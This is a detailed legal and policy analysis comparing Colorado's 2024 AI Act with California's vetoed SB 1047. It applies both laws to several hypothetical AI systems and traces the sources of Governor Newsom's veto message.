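### A résumé-ranking tool from vendor to applicant

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks résumés, and a Denver logistics company with 400 employees uses it on the 300 Colorado residents who apply for one job. The act would have imposed duties on both companies from 1 February 2026.

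The vendor had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It had to give the employer documents that covered:

- the tool's purpose, its foreseeable uses and any uses known to be harmful;
- the types of data the vendor had trained it on, and how the vendor had checked that data for bias;
- its known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
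- how the vendor had tested it and what it had done to reduce those risks;
- how a person should use and monitor it.

The documents had to contain whatever else the employer needed to meet its own duties, though the vendor could withhold trade secrets. The vendor also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that the tool had probably discriminated, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known customers.

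The employer also had a duty of reasonable care, and it needed a risk management programme, a policy setting out the principles, procedures and staff it used to find and reduce discrimination. One programme could cover several tools. The programme had to be reasonable given the company's size and a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's.

The employer then had to complete an impact assessment describing the tool's purpose, its input data and outputs, how well it performed, what risks of discrimination it posed and how the employer would monitor it. The employer had to repeat the assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification becoming available. It had to keep the records for three years after it stopped using the tool.

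Before making its decision, the employer had to send all three hundred applicants a notice that described the tool in plain language and explained what the employer was using it to decide. It then had to tell each of the 299 people who did not get the job the principal reasons for the decision, how and how much the tool had contributed, what type of data the tool had processed and where the data came from. It also had to let them correct wrong personal data and appeal. A human had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible, except where an appeal was not in the applicant's interest, for example because delay might endanger someone's life. The bill that Rodriguez introduced did not include any of these rights to an explanation, correction or appeal.

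These were probably the hardest duties for an employer to carry out. An employer could easily tell an applicant that the tool had ranked her 140th, but if the tool ran on a large language model, the employer might have had no reliable way to find out why.

An employer could also become a developer by substantially modifying the tool, which the act defined as making any deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Retraining the ranker on the company's past hires might well have qualified, since the tool could learn to repeat old biases. Even a fine-tuning job that cost two dollars could have made someone a developer in Colorado, but not in California, because SB 1047 measured fine-tuning by compute and cost.

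### Relief for small employers

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk management programme, the impact assessment, and the public statement about its systems. It still had to use reasonable care, notify applicants, explain rejections, and offer corrections and appeals.

The relief came with conditions that applied for as long as the company used the system. The company could not train the system on its own data, and it had to keep to the intended uses that the developer had disclosed. It also had to pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

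Under that last condition, a ten-person firm that bought a purpose-made résumé ranker could qualify. If the same firm asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank the résumés, it probably could not, because the chatbot's maker would not have disclosed hiring as an intended use. The firm would then have needed the same kind of programme and assessment as the company with 400 employees. This had some logic, since nobody had tested the chatbot for hiring. But small firms were perhaps the most likely to use a chatbot this way and the least likely to know that doing so gave them more legal duties.

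### Whether a chatbot's maker became a developer

Under Colorado's law, an AI lab with customers in the state counted as a developer even if its systems were not high-risk, but the main duties applied only to developers of high-risk systems. If an employer used the lab's chatbot to rank job applicants, it was unclear whether that use made the chatbot a high-risk system and gave the lab duties it never expected.

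An employer that made a lab's chatbot a substantial factor in hiring, a consequential decision, was probably using a high-risk system under the act's wording. The lab's duty of care, however, covered only risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of the system. If the lab's terms of service prohibited use in hiring, the employer's use was neither intended nor contracted. If the lab had licensed the model to a recruitment company for ranking candidates, that use was both intended and contracted. The act gave no clear answer for a lab that sold general access and neither mentioned nor prohibited hiring.

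The committee's version had no such limit on the duty of care. Rodriguez added it in the floor amendment that removed general-purpose models from the bill, which suggests that he meant both changes to protect the makers of general-purpose technology. But he left some of the documentation duties without this limit. Developers had to describe "reasonably foreseeable uses", and any lab can foresee that some employer will use a chatbot to sort job applications. Under a literal reading of the bill, the lab might have owed that employer documents about this use even if it had forbidden it.

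It was also unclear whether the act covered the lab when a vendor built a hiring product on the lab's model. The vendor was plainly the product's developer, but the lab could argue that it had supplied only a model and that the act regulated systems. One exemption supported this argument by referring to research on "an artificial intelligence system or model", as if the two were different. But the earlier versions of the bill had defined a general-purpose model as a form of AI system.

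No court had to settle any of this, because the duties never took effect. Edits proposed in a marked-up copy of the act on the Colorado General Assembly's website would have made the lab's position much safer by limiting "developer" to companies that designed a system specifically to be high-risk, substantially modified a high-risk system, or turned another system into one. They would also have restored a test of the designer's intent, much like the one in the original bill.

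### Polis's reservations and the June letter

When Polis signed the law, he described its reach in two ways in a letter to legislators. He wrote that it targeted high-risk systems involved in consequential decisions, in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. He also called it a "complex compliance regime" that applied, with few exceptions, to every company making or using AI in the state, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The first description is more accurate. The law's definition of a developer included nearly everyone who made AI, but most of them would only have had to tell consumers that they were dealing with a machine.

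Governor Jared Polis worried mainly that differing state laws could slow innovation and deter competition, The Sum & Substance reported. He hoped for a national law instead, and if Congress did not pass one that overrode state laws, he wanted the legislature to amend the act. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

Less than a month later, on 13 June, the State of Colorado (2024) issued an open letter from Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself. They wrote that local businesses feared an "overly broad definition of AI" combined with duties to disclose its use in advance. They promised to work on five changes:

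- narrow the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones;
- focus regulation on developers of high-risk systems instead of smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy;
- replace disclosure in advance with investigations by the attorney general after the fact;
- make clear that consumers would appeal to the attorney general;
- consider other ways to make the state welcoming to innovation, especially for early-stage companies.

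Shifting duties to developers would have helped the ten-person firm with the chatbot, but it would have been hard to combine with the words "when deployed". A developer cannot reasonably carry most of the burden for a use it does not know about, so a law aimed mainly at developers has to rely more on what they intend their products to do. That would have taken Colorado back towards the test in Rodriguez's first draft. The law would still have covered developers whose products helped to make consequential decisions, so it would not have been much like SB 1047.

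The proposals on disclosure and appeals would have changed more for the job applicant. Under the act, she could appeal to the employer and in most cases have a person reconsider her application. Under the letter's plan, she would have had to persuade the attorney general to investigate. Without a notice, she might never have learned that a tool had ranked her, and so might not have known to complain.

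The legislature could not make any of these changes before its next session began in January 2025 unless someone called a special session, which The Colorado Sun (2024) described as highly unlikely. Rodriguez again sponsored the replacement law, SB 26-189, which Polis did not sign until May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

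## Seven AI systems under both bills

The seven systems below show where the coverage tests of SB 1047 and SB 24-205 overlapped and what both missed. The comparison assumes that both bills took effect as the legislatures passed them in 2024, that every company does business in Colorado, and that the people affected live there. The frontier model is the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which costs about $142 million to train.

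| System | Who had duties under SB 1047 | Who had duties under SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on a frontier model | The lab, for critical harm | Whoever offers the chatbot, but only to disclose that it is AI |
| The same model ranking job applicants | The lab, for critical harm | The employer and the tool's vendor, possibly the lab, for discrimination |
| Credit-scoring model trained for $3,000 | Nobody | The lender and the model's maker, for discrimination |
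| Small model that designs biological molecules | Nobody | Nobody |
| Open-weight frontier model, cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards | The original lab, for critical harm, but the text is unclear about the altered copy | Nobody, unless someone uses it for a consequential decision |
| Small model that balances an electric grid | Nobody | Probably nobody, possibly a city-owned utility, for discrimination |
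| Frontier model used only inside the lab | The lab, for critical harm | Nobody, unless the lab uses it for a consequential decision |

### A chatbot and a hiring tool on the same model

SB 1047 covered the chatbot's model because its training passed both thresholds. The lab would have had duties before anyone used the chatbot. If another company built the chatbot on the lab's model, the product was a derivative because it combined the model with other software, and that company had no duties. If the lab broke the rules and caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the model's compute cost, or about $14 million, for a first violation and 30 per cent, or about $42 million, for a later one.

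In Colorado, a chatbot that only answered questions was not a high-risk system. The act excluded chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, and Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought this condition might encourage ethical conduct without direct regulation. But the incentive was weak because the exclusion made little legal difference. Whoever offered the chatbot only had to make sure users knew it was AI.

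The act did not specify who had to make a consequential decision. Suppose a Denver resident asks the chatbot which health insurance to buy and follows its advice. Under a literal reading, her choice is a consequential decision because it affects the terms on which she gets insurance, and the chatbot was a substantial factor in it. Under the more natural reading, only decisions by the insurer or someone else who controls access to the insurance count. The act's duties fit the second reading better, since nobody needs a statement of reasons or an appeal for a decision they made themselves.

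If an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants, nothing changes under SB 1047, which does not count unfairly rejecting applicants as a critical harm. The employer and its software vendor have no duties, and the lab does not have to send the attorney general a new compliance statement, because it has already sent one for the underlying model.

Under Colorado's law, the ranking is a substantial factor in an employment decision, so the employer is a deployer and the vendor is a developer. Both must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues thought algorithmic discrimination included disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one protected group at a disadvantage. A tool that marked applicants down for career gaps, and so rejected more women, could be a problem even if nobody intended it. Polis had asked legislators to focus on intentional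 discrimination instead.

The act left unclear whether the lab was also a developer of the hiring tool. Faegre Drinker described a developer as someone who creates a high-risk system or substantially modifies a system, which would probably exclude a lab that sells only general access to its model. But the act's definition on its face included makers of any AI system. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, published in December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked the legislature to add "high-risk" to the definition. They also complained that the law expected developers to predict how customers would use their systems.

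A lab would have had duties under both laws if it used its own model to rank its job applicants. SB 1047 required a safety assessment before this use, and Colorado's law required an impact assessment and notices to applicants. The lab would not have had to write Colorado's developer documentation unless it also supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. The two assessments would have had little in common, since testing whether a model can help make a weapon does not show whether it ranks older applicants too low.

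The bills also gave different weight to compliance. If a company met Colorado's specific requirements, a court had to presume that it had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. Under SB 1047, a good safety protocol was relevant but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care.

### A credit score for $3,000

At $2 a chip-hour, $3,000 pays for about 2.2 × 10^21 operations. SB 1047's thresholds are roughly 46,000 times that much compute and 33,000 times that cost.

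In Colorado, the model was a high-risk system if its score helped a lender decide whether to approve a loan or what interest to charge. Rice and colleagues pointed out that the act, unlike state privacy laws, did not exempt companies with little revenue or data, so even a lender with three employees had duties. If the lender trained the model on its own past loans, it was also a developer, and it lost the relief for small deployers because it had used its own data.

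The act, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, offered mortgage lenders an exemption that other lenders did not have. It exempted systems developed or approved by a company that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, such as Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of the country's home loans. A lender that used their software to assess borrowers would have been exempt from the act for that system, whether or not the software discriminated.

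### A model that designs molecules

SB 1047's list of critical harms began with mass casualties from a biological weapon, but the bill did not cover small biological models, even dangerous ones. Suppose a start-up trains one on genetic sequences, using 10^24 operations at a cost of about $1.4 million. The compute is ten times the provisional threshold for such models in Biden's executive order, so the company would have had to report to the federal government while the order was in force. But it is a hundredth of SB 1047's compute threshold, and the cost is about a seventieth of the bill's minimum.

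SB 1047 could still have been relevant in two situations. One was whistleblowing, since the bill protected frontier-lab employees who reported any dangerous model, including the start-up's. It also protected unpaid advisers who helped assess such risks at the lab, but it covered the start-up's own employees only if the start-up was a contractor of a frontier lab.

In the other situation, a frontier chatbot used the small model as a tool. The chatbot's developer could have been responsible only if the chatbot materially contributed to the tool's ability to do harm. If the chatbot turned a beginner's vague request into a workable design task, its developer might have been responsible for the result. If an expert ran the design tool and the chatbot only converted the files, its developer probably would not have been responsible.

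Colorado's law did not cover the molecule model either, because designing a molecule does not decide whether a particular person gets health care. The act also exempted most research done before a product reached the market, and research supporting an application to the Food and Drug Administration. A hospital that used the model to choose a patient's treatment might have been a deployer. It would then have had to check, for example, whether the model worked worse for patients of one ethnic group, but not whether someone could use it to design a pathogen.

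### A frontier model without its safeguards

Suppose the lab publishes its model's weights, and someone spends $200 on fine-tuning so that the model no longer refuses questions about weapons. SB 1047 put no duties on that person, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million.

The lab's responsibility depended partly on whether the altered copy was a covered model derivative. If it was, the lab could not publish the weights when doing so would create an unreasonable risk that such copies would cause a critical harm. But read literally, the enrolled text did not count such a cheap fine-tune as a derivative, so the lab's duties applied only to the original model.

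Under SB 1047, as reproduced online in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy modified without fine-tuning was a derivative whatever the modification cost. Fine-tuning meant adjusting the weights by exposing the model to additional data. Read literally, the bill therefore counted a copy as a derivative if someone disabled its safeguards by editing the weights directly, but not if they did it by training the model on a few dozen examples. The Legislature can hardly have wanted the lab's responsibility to depend on this difference, which is a good reason to treat both copies as derivatives.

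The lab could still have argued that its model made no difference. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would not be liable if a malicious actor could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. Very few malicious actors can build a $142 million model, so this defence would rarely have worked. The lab would have had a better case if another company's open-weight model was just as capable, but the bill did not say whether that was a defence. The lab could not have protected itself through its licence either, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to users.

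Colorado's law did not apply to the removal of safeguards in itself. A company that removed them might have become a developer if the change created a foreseeable risk of discrimination, for example because the model no longer refused to rank people by ethnicity. But the duties to prevent discrimination would have applied only if someone then used the model for a consequential decision.

### A small model on the electric grid

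An electric grid clearly fell within SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure, but the bill addressed the damage that covered models might do to infrastructure. It did not regulate the small models that help run it. The bill's shutdown rule did require developers to consider, before switching off a covered model, whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure.

Besides size, the bill's conduct requirement was an obstacle. If a utility used a frontier model to run the grid and the model caused a blackout by mistake, that might not have been a critical harm. For damage by a model acting with little oversight, the bill required conduct that, in a human, would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A mistake involving none of these would have counted only if a court applied the broader category of comparably grave harms.

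Colorado's law did not cover ordinary grid balancing, the moment-to-moment matching of electricity supply to demand. It is less clear whether the law covered a model that chooses which neighbourhoods lose power during a shortage. That decision denies electricity to particular people, and the law covered decisions about "an essential government service", a term it did not define. If electricity from a city-owned utility was such a service, the utility had to take care that the cuts did not unlawfully discriminate, for example against one ethnic group. If the term meant only services such as benefits and permits, the utility had no such duty.

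The narrower reading seems stronger because legislators removed essential utilities from the list of decision areas on 2 May 2024. Neither reading would have covered a privately owned utility. Even so, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked the legislature to add "systems or infrastructure optimization tools" to the list of excluded technologies, perhaps because they were not sure.

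The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk environments, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data. In covering the veto, the reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, quoted by Mowshowitz, gave electrical grids and medical records as examples of what smaller models sometimes handle. Handling either would not have brought a system under Colorado's law, even though that law was based on use.

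Sensitive data did not make a system high-risk either, though it partly determined how thorough a deployer's risk management programme had to be. A system that summarises medical records was high-risk only if someone used the summary in a consequential decision, such as whether a patient gets an operation. Even then, a hospital might have claimed an exemption for AI recommendations that a health-care provider has to act on and that "are not considered to be high risk". The act did not say what "high risk" meant here. If it had the act's usual meaning, the exemption did almost nothing, because the main duties applied only to high-risk systems. If it meant medically dangerous, the exemption could have covered many routine decisions about care.

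### A model that never leaves the lab

SB 1047's duties on security, shutdown and the safety protocol applied even if a lab only trained and tested a model and never sold or published it. Such a lab also had to report to the attorney general if the model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought SB 1047 was unclear about in-house use because its ban on risky models mentioned only commercial and public use. The enrolled text resolved this by extending the ban and the safety assessment to any use other than training the model, evaluating it, or complying with the law.

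The new wording also left unclear whether a lab had to assess a model it used only to write training data for the next one. The exception was for training "the covered model", which most naturally means the model in use, so the lab would have had to assess that model first. A lab could have argued that the phrase also included a successor above the thresholds, but that reading would have let it use a dangerous model extensively to build a more powerful one without ever completing the assessment.

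It was also unclear how often the lab had to report. The lab had to send a compliance statement within 30 days of the first in-house use, but annual statements were due only while the model remained in "commercial or public use". The lab therefore had to report every year if writing software for its products counted as commercial use, but only once if commercial use meant selling access to the model.

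Colorado's law exempted research, testing and development before deployment, except testing under real-world conditions. It did not cover a lab that used its model to write code or run experiments. If the lab used the same model to decide whom to hire or dismiss, it became a deployer, even though nobody outside the company could use the model.

### What enacting both laws would have covered

Only the hiring tool plainly triggered the main duties of both bills. Both also covered the public chatbot, but Colorado's only required whoever offered it to disclose that it was AI. A state that enacted both would have duplicated few duties, because SB 1047 required the lab to prevent disasters, while Colorado's bill mainly required the employer and the vendor to prevent discrimination.

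If both bills had been enacted, they would still have left out the molecule model and, most likely, the grid model. SB 1047 used the scale of training as a sign of danger, and Colorado's law covered decisions about a person's access to a job, a loan or another listed good. Neither would have covered a system that was trained on a small scale and could hurt thousands of people without making such a decision.

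A law that covered only models above SB 1047's thresholds, and only in uses that Colorado classed as high-risk, would have excluded the chatbot and the model without safeguards. It would have covered only the hiring tool and any similar use inside the lab. A legislature would have needed different criteria to cover the molecule and grid models. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, which could cover the grid model. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, which would have covered the molecule model.

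## What the veto message said and where its wording came from

In his message of 29 September 2024 to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) presented the dispute over SB 1047 as a choice between two ways of deciding which AI systems to regulate. The state could set a threshold based on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, or it could "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected that the bill's reliance on cost and compute made it too narrow in one respect and too broad in another.

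### Too few models and too many uses

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that a law excluding them could give the public a false sense of security. He gave no example, but a small model for designing biological molecules would fit.

Newsom also thought the bill covered too much. He wrote that its requirements did not depend on whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" or "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data", and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

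These objections are compatible. If compute is a poor guide to danger, a law that relies on it will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. But the objections call for different amendments. Lowering the threshold would have covered more small models, including many harmless ones. Limiting the bill to high-risk uses would have exempted large models not yet put to such uses. Newsom did not propose either change or indicate which objection mattered more to him. He also wrote that "adaptability is critical" without mentioning that the bill let a state agency reset the compute thresholds every year.

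The wording is loose in places. The sentence about small models ends with a worry about curtailing innovation, which is a reason to cover fewer models. The complaint about basic functions is harder to interpret, because SB 1047 had no rules for particular functions. Newsom probably meant that a lab had the same duties whether its customers used the model for trivial or dangerous things. Mark Lemley, a law professor, made a similar point before the veto in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* He accepted that some AI projects, such as autonomous weapons, posed real risks, but thought that applying the bill's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry "seems like overkill." Probably no one would spend $100 million on a model that only writes poems, but many people do use very large models to write them.

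The governor's staff gave the objection about deployment more publicity. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), the press release of the same day, quoted the passage on high-risk environments and basic functions but not the one on smaller models. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), in Fortune, reported that Newsom had called for a future bill that "focuses only on" AI in high-risk environments that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. That goes beyond the veto message, in which Newsom objected that SB 1047 left those factors out but did not ask for a law that considers nothing else.

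### What Newsom accepted

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, that the state should set proactive guardrails, and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

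SB 1047 centred on a written safety protocol, so this part of the message reads rather like an argument for signing the bill. Mowshowitz, who went through the message line by line, found the passage hard to reconcile with a veto.

Newsom criticised the bill for ignoring deployment, but the research he asked for was about models. He would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define that phrase, but the Office of the Governor of California said a group of outside experts would help produce an analysis of "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". This presumably meant studying how quickly the most capable models were improving and which of their new abilities might be dangerous. Such a study could help a legislature decide where to set a compute threshold, or whether to use some other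 measure of capability, but it would be of little help in deciding which employers or landlords a law should cover.

The bill's sponsors thought the delay was a risk. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the bill urgent and warned that catastrophic threats from AI might emerge quickly.

### Why lawyers thought of Colorado and Europe

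Some lawyers read the sentence about high-risk environments as a hint about the next bill. Covington's lawyers, on Inside Global Tech, linked it to Colorado's act and to AB 2930, a California bill on automated decisions that had failed a month earlier. The law firm Jones Walker, in National Law Review's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Act*, thought Newsom was signalling that he preferred something closer to the EU AI Act, though "without specifically stating so".

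Colorado's act and the EU Act both use the term "high-risk" and both classify systems by their purpose. Colorado's was the most prominent American law of this kind and had passed just four months before the veto. If Newsom or his staff had it in mind, they might well have written a sentence like the one in the veto message.

Newsom did not mention Colorado, AB 2930 or the EU, and he did not use Colorado's terms. Colorado's act refers to high-risk systems and consequential decisions, while Newsom wrote of high-risk "environments" and "critical decision-making." His third factor, sensitive data, is not part of Colorado's coverage test.

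The comparison with Europe has a further problem because the EU Act also regulates models by training compute. Someone who wanted California to follow the EU would have had no reason to object to a compute threshold as such. Some of the people urging a veto also used Europe as a warning. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups sent Newsom a joint letter that August, complaining that an EU official had praised SB 1047 for aligning California's policy with Europe's. They did not want California to follow Europe's "tech-skeptical lead".

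The law firms were writing for clients who wanted to know what to expect next. Their interpretations are reasonable predictions, but they are not evidence of what Newsom's office read when drafting the message.

### Newsom's own earlier texts

Newsom had signed official California texts with similar vocabulary before Colorado's bill existed. One was Executive Order N-12-23 of 6 September 2023, on how state government should use generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like). The State of California's *Executive order* (2023) required agencies to report on the risks of "high-risk use cases", such as using generative AI to make "a consequential decision affecting access to essential goods and services". "Consequential decision" later became the central term of Colorado's coverage test.

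In the veto message, Newsom cited a different part of this order, which directed emergency and security agencies to analyse how generative AI might threaten the state's energy infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. He mentioned this work to show that his administration took catastrophic risk seriously. The order therefore covered both high-risk uses in the state's own purchasing and catastrophic threats to infrastructure, and Newsom seems to have seen no conflict between the two in 2023.

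The other text was AB 302, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2023. It required only that the Department of Technology list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies used or planned to use. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2023) defined these as systems that assist or replace human decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. This definition bases coverage on how a system is used, and it is very close to the one Rodriguez proposed in Colorado six months later.

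| Text | Term for risk | Term for decisions | Role of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California executive order, September 2023 | "high-risk use cases" | "consequential decision" | Guidelines on buying AI had to address data privacy |
| AB 302, October 2023 | "high-risk automated decision system" | decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect" | The inventory had to list the types of personal information used |
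| Colorado's act, May 2024 | high-risk system | "consequential decision" | None in the coverage test |
| Veto message, September 2024 | "high-risk environments" | "critical decision-making" | "the use of sensitive data" |

The two California texts fit the message a little better than Colorado's act does, because both at least address data. The executive order also told agencies to build on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that includes extra protection for data about "sensitive domains" such as health, work and finance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reprinted those principles in its June analysis of SB 1047. All three of Newsom's factors could have come from this material even if no one in his office had read Colorado's act. However, none of the texts in the table matches his wording exactly,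 and phrases like these were common in AI policy by 2024.

The day after the veto, Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that use-based regulation might come next, giving the EU Act and the Blueprint as examples. Ball, a policy writer who thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill, argued that California already had such rules, because Newsom's order had led to a requirement that companies seeking state contracts document their uses of generative AI. The list of decisions that Ball quoted matches the one in AB 302 word for word.

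The state's first inventory under AB 302 was nearly finished when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026), all but a few agencies, which asked for more time, returned their results before 1 September 2024, and they reported no high-risk systems in use. AB 302 covered agencies including the California State University, the parole board and the bodies that license many professions. Perhaps none of them used software to help make significant decisions about people, but it seems at least as likely that they read the definition narrowly, since they were reporting on themselves.

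### The campaign to regulate applications

For months before the veto, opponents of SB 1047 had been telling California to regulate uses of AI. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, objected that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the statement in June. Newsom later made a similar complaint in similar words.

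The best-known version of the argument came from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who co-founded the education company Coursera. In Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Inspecting the motor does not show whether the blender is safe. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or build motors too weak to be useful. Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications and not of models, an idea he credited to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. (The analogy is weaker for a model that can do serious harm without anyone building a product around it.)

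Ng repeated the argument for a wider audience in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), which TIME published on 29 August, the day after the Assembly passed the bill. He ended with an appeal to the governor. He wanted the state to fund research into harms not yet identified and then to target AI's "harmful applications". Newsom's message makes roughly the same case for more evidence and attention to how AI is used.

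The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly a hundred AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that regulation normally begins when a company deploys technology to consumers. The firm argued that federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, so the state should penalise bad conduct and leave development alone. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, an account by the bill's supporters, described the firm's campaign as especially public and confrontational. NetChoice and its allies told Newsom that the bill's basic flaw was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that held "bad actors" responsible. Newsom also used that phrase in his message, but it is a common one.

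Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often grouped with these critics, made a somewhat different argument. Li (2024) set out her case against the bill in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August. According to CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which publicised the essay a day later, she was worried about penalties and restrictions on open-source development. heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* adds that she thought developers could not foresee every misuse, and that the bill did not address existing problems. Her connection with Newsom is better documented than Ng's, since he named her on the day of the veto as one of the experts who would help the state. But that does not show that she had any part in the wording.

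On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom that SB 1047 concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times replied in an editorial supporting the bill, *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), that good laws against present misuse did not remove the need to anticipate future harms.

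Newsom drew the same distinction in public a month later. At a Salesforce conference in San Francisco on 17 September, he said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He feared the bill would have a chilling effect on AI development in California and described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical".

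The closest match with any opponent's text is in a different sentence of the message, about federal work on AI safety. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener in August that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Newsom used the same eight-word phrase to describe the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. Coincidence seems unlikely, although both may have taken the phrase from someone else. After the veto, Lofgren repeated her view that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The textual evidence of borrowing is therefore stronger for Newsom's demand for evidence than for his sentence about deployment.

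Documents show that Newsom had signed two California texts with use-based vocabulary, that opponents had asked him to regulate misuse instead of models, and that he had adopted one of their distinctions twelve days before the veto. Who wrote the sentence about high-risk environments, and what they drew on, can only be inferred. The argument most likely came from the bill's opponents, and the vocabulary from California's own documents or general usage. Much less evidence suggests that the sentence came from Colorado.

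The campaign also suggests that Newsom may have wanted narrow laws. When opponents spoke of regulating applications, they mostly had such laws in mind. Ng's examples were a federal bill on deepfake pornography and action against fake product reviews. TechNet had even asked Colorado to consider a task force instead of a broad law on uses. Most of the seventeen AI bills that Newsom signed that month were also narrow, covering matters such as election deepfakes, digital replicas of performers, and health insurers' use of AI to review treatment. His word "surgical" fits such laws better than it fits one as broad as Colorado's.

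Even so, Newsom did not follow the principle consistently. He signed AB 2013, which required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The law exempted systems built for a few purposes, such as operating aircraft, but otherwise applied whether or not anyone used the system for something harmful.

### Whether Newsom meant it

The objection about small models can't be traced to a source in the same way. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill's thresholds would soon cover too many start-ups. In its final request for a veto, on 6 September, CalChamber (2024) objected to liability, shutdown requirements and the duty of computing providers to check their customers, but Newsom raised none of these points. The nearest precedent was an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in which staff thought it "not unthinkable"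 that a model trained with a tenth of the bill's compute threshold might one day cause a critical harm. But the committee supported the bill and gave regulators the power to change the thresholds.

Supporters of the bill found this part of the message the hardest to believe. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, asked whether anyone in California thought Newsom had vetoed the bill because it wasn't comprehensive enough. In her post, which Mowshowitz reproduced, she attributed the veto to lobbying and said there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as making it easy for small companies to enter the market. Mowshowitz was sure that a lower threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign. He suggested concern for the industry, pressure from lobbyists, and Newsom's presidential ambitions as other motives. He considered the objection about deployment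 a real position, but a mistaken one.

Michael Cohen, another critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any stage that the bill did not go far enough. When Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments but its backers had not accepted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He mentioned no such offer in his SB 1047 message.

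Some of Newsom's allies apparently missed his objection. Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just criticised the bill for not regulating small models. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to show that they were acting on principle.

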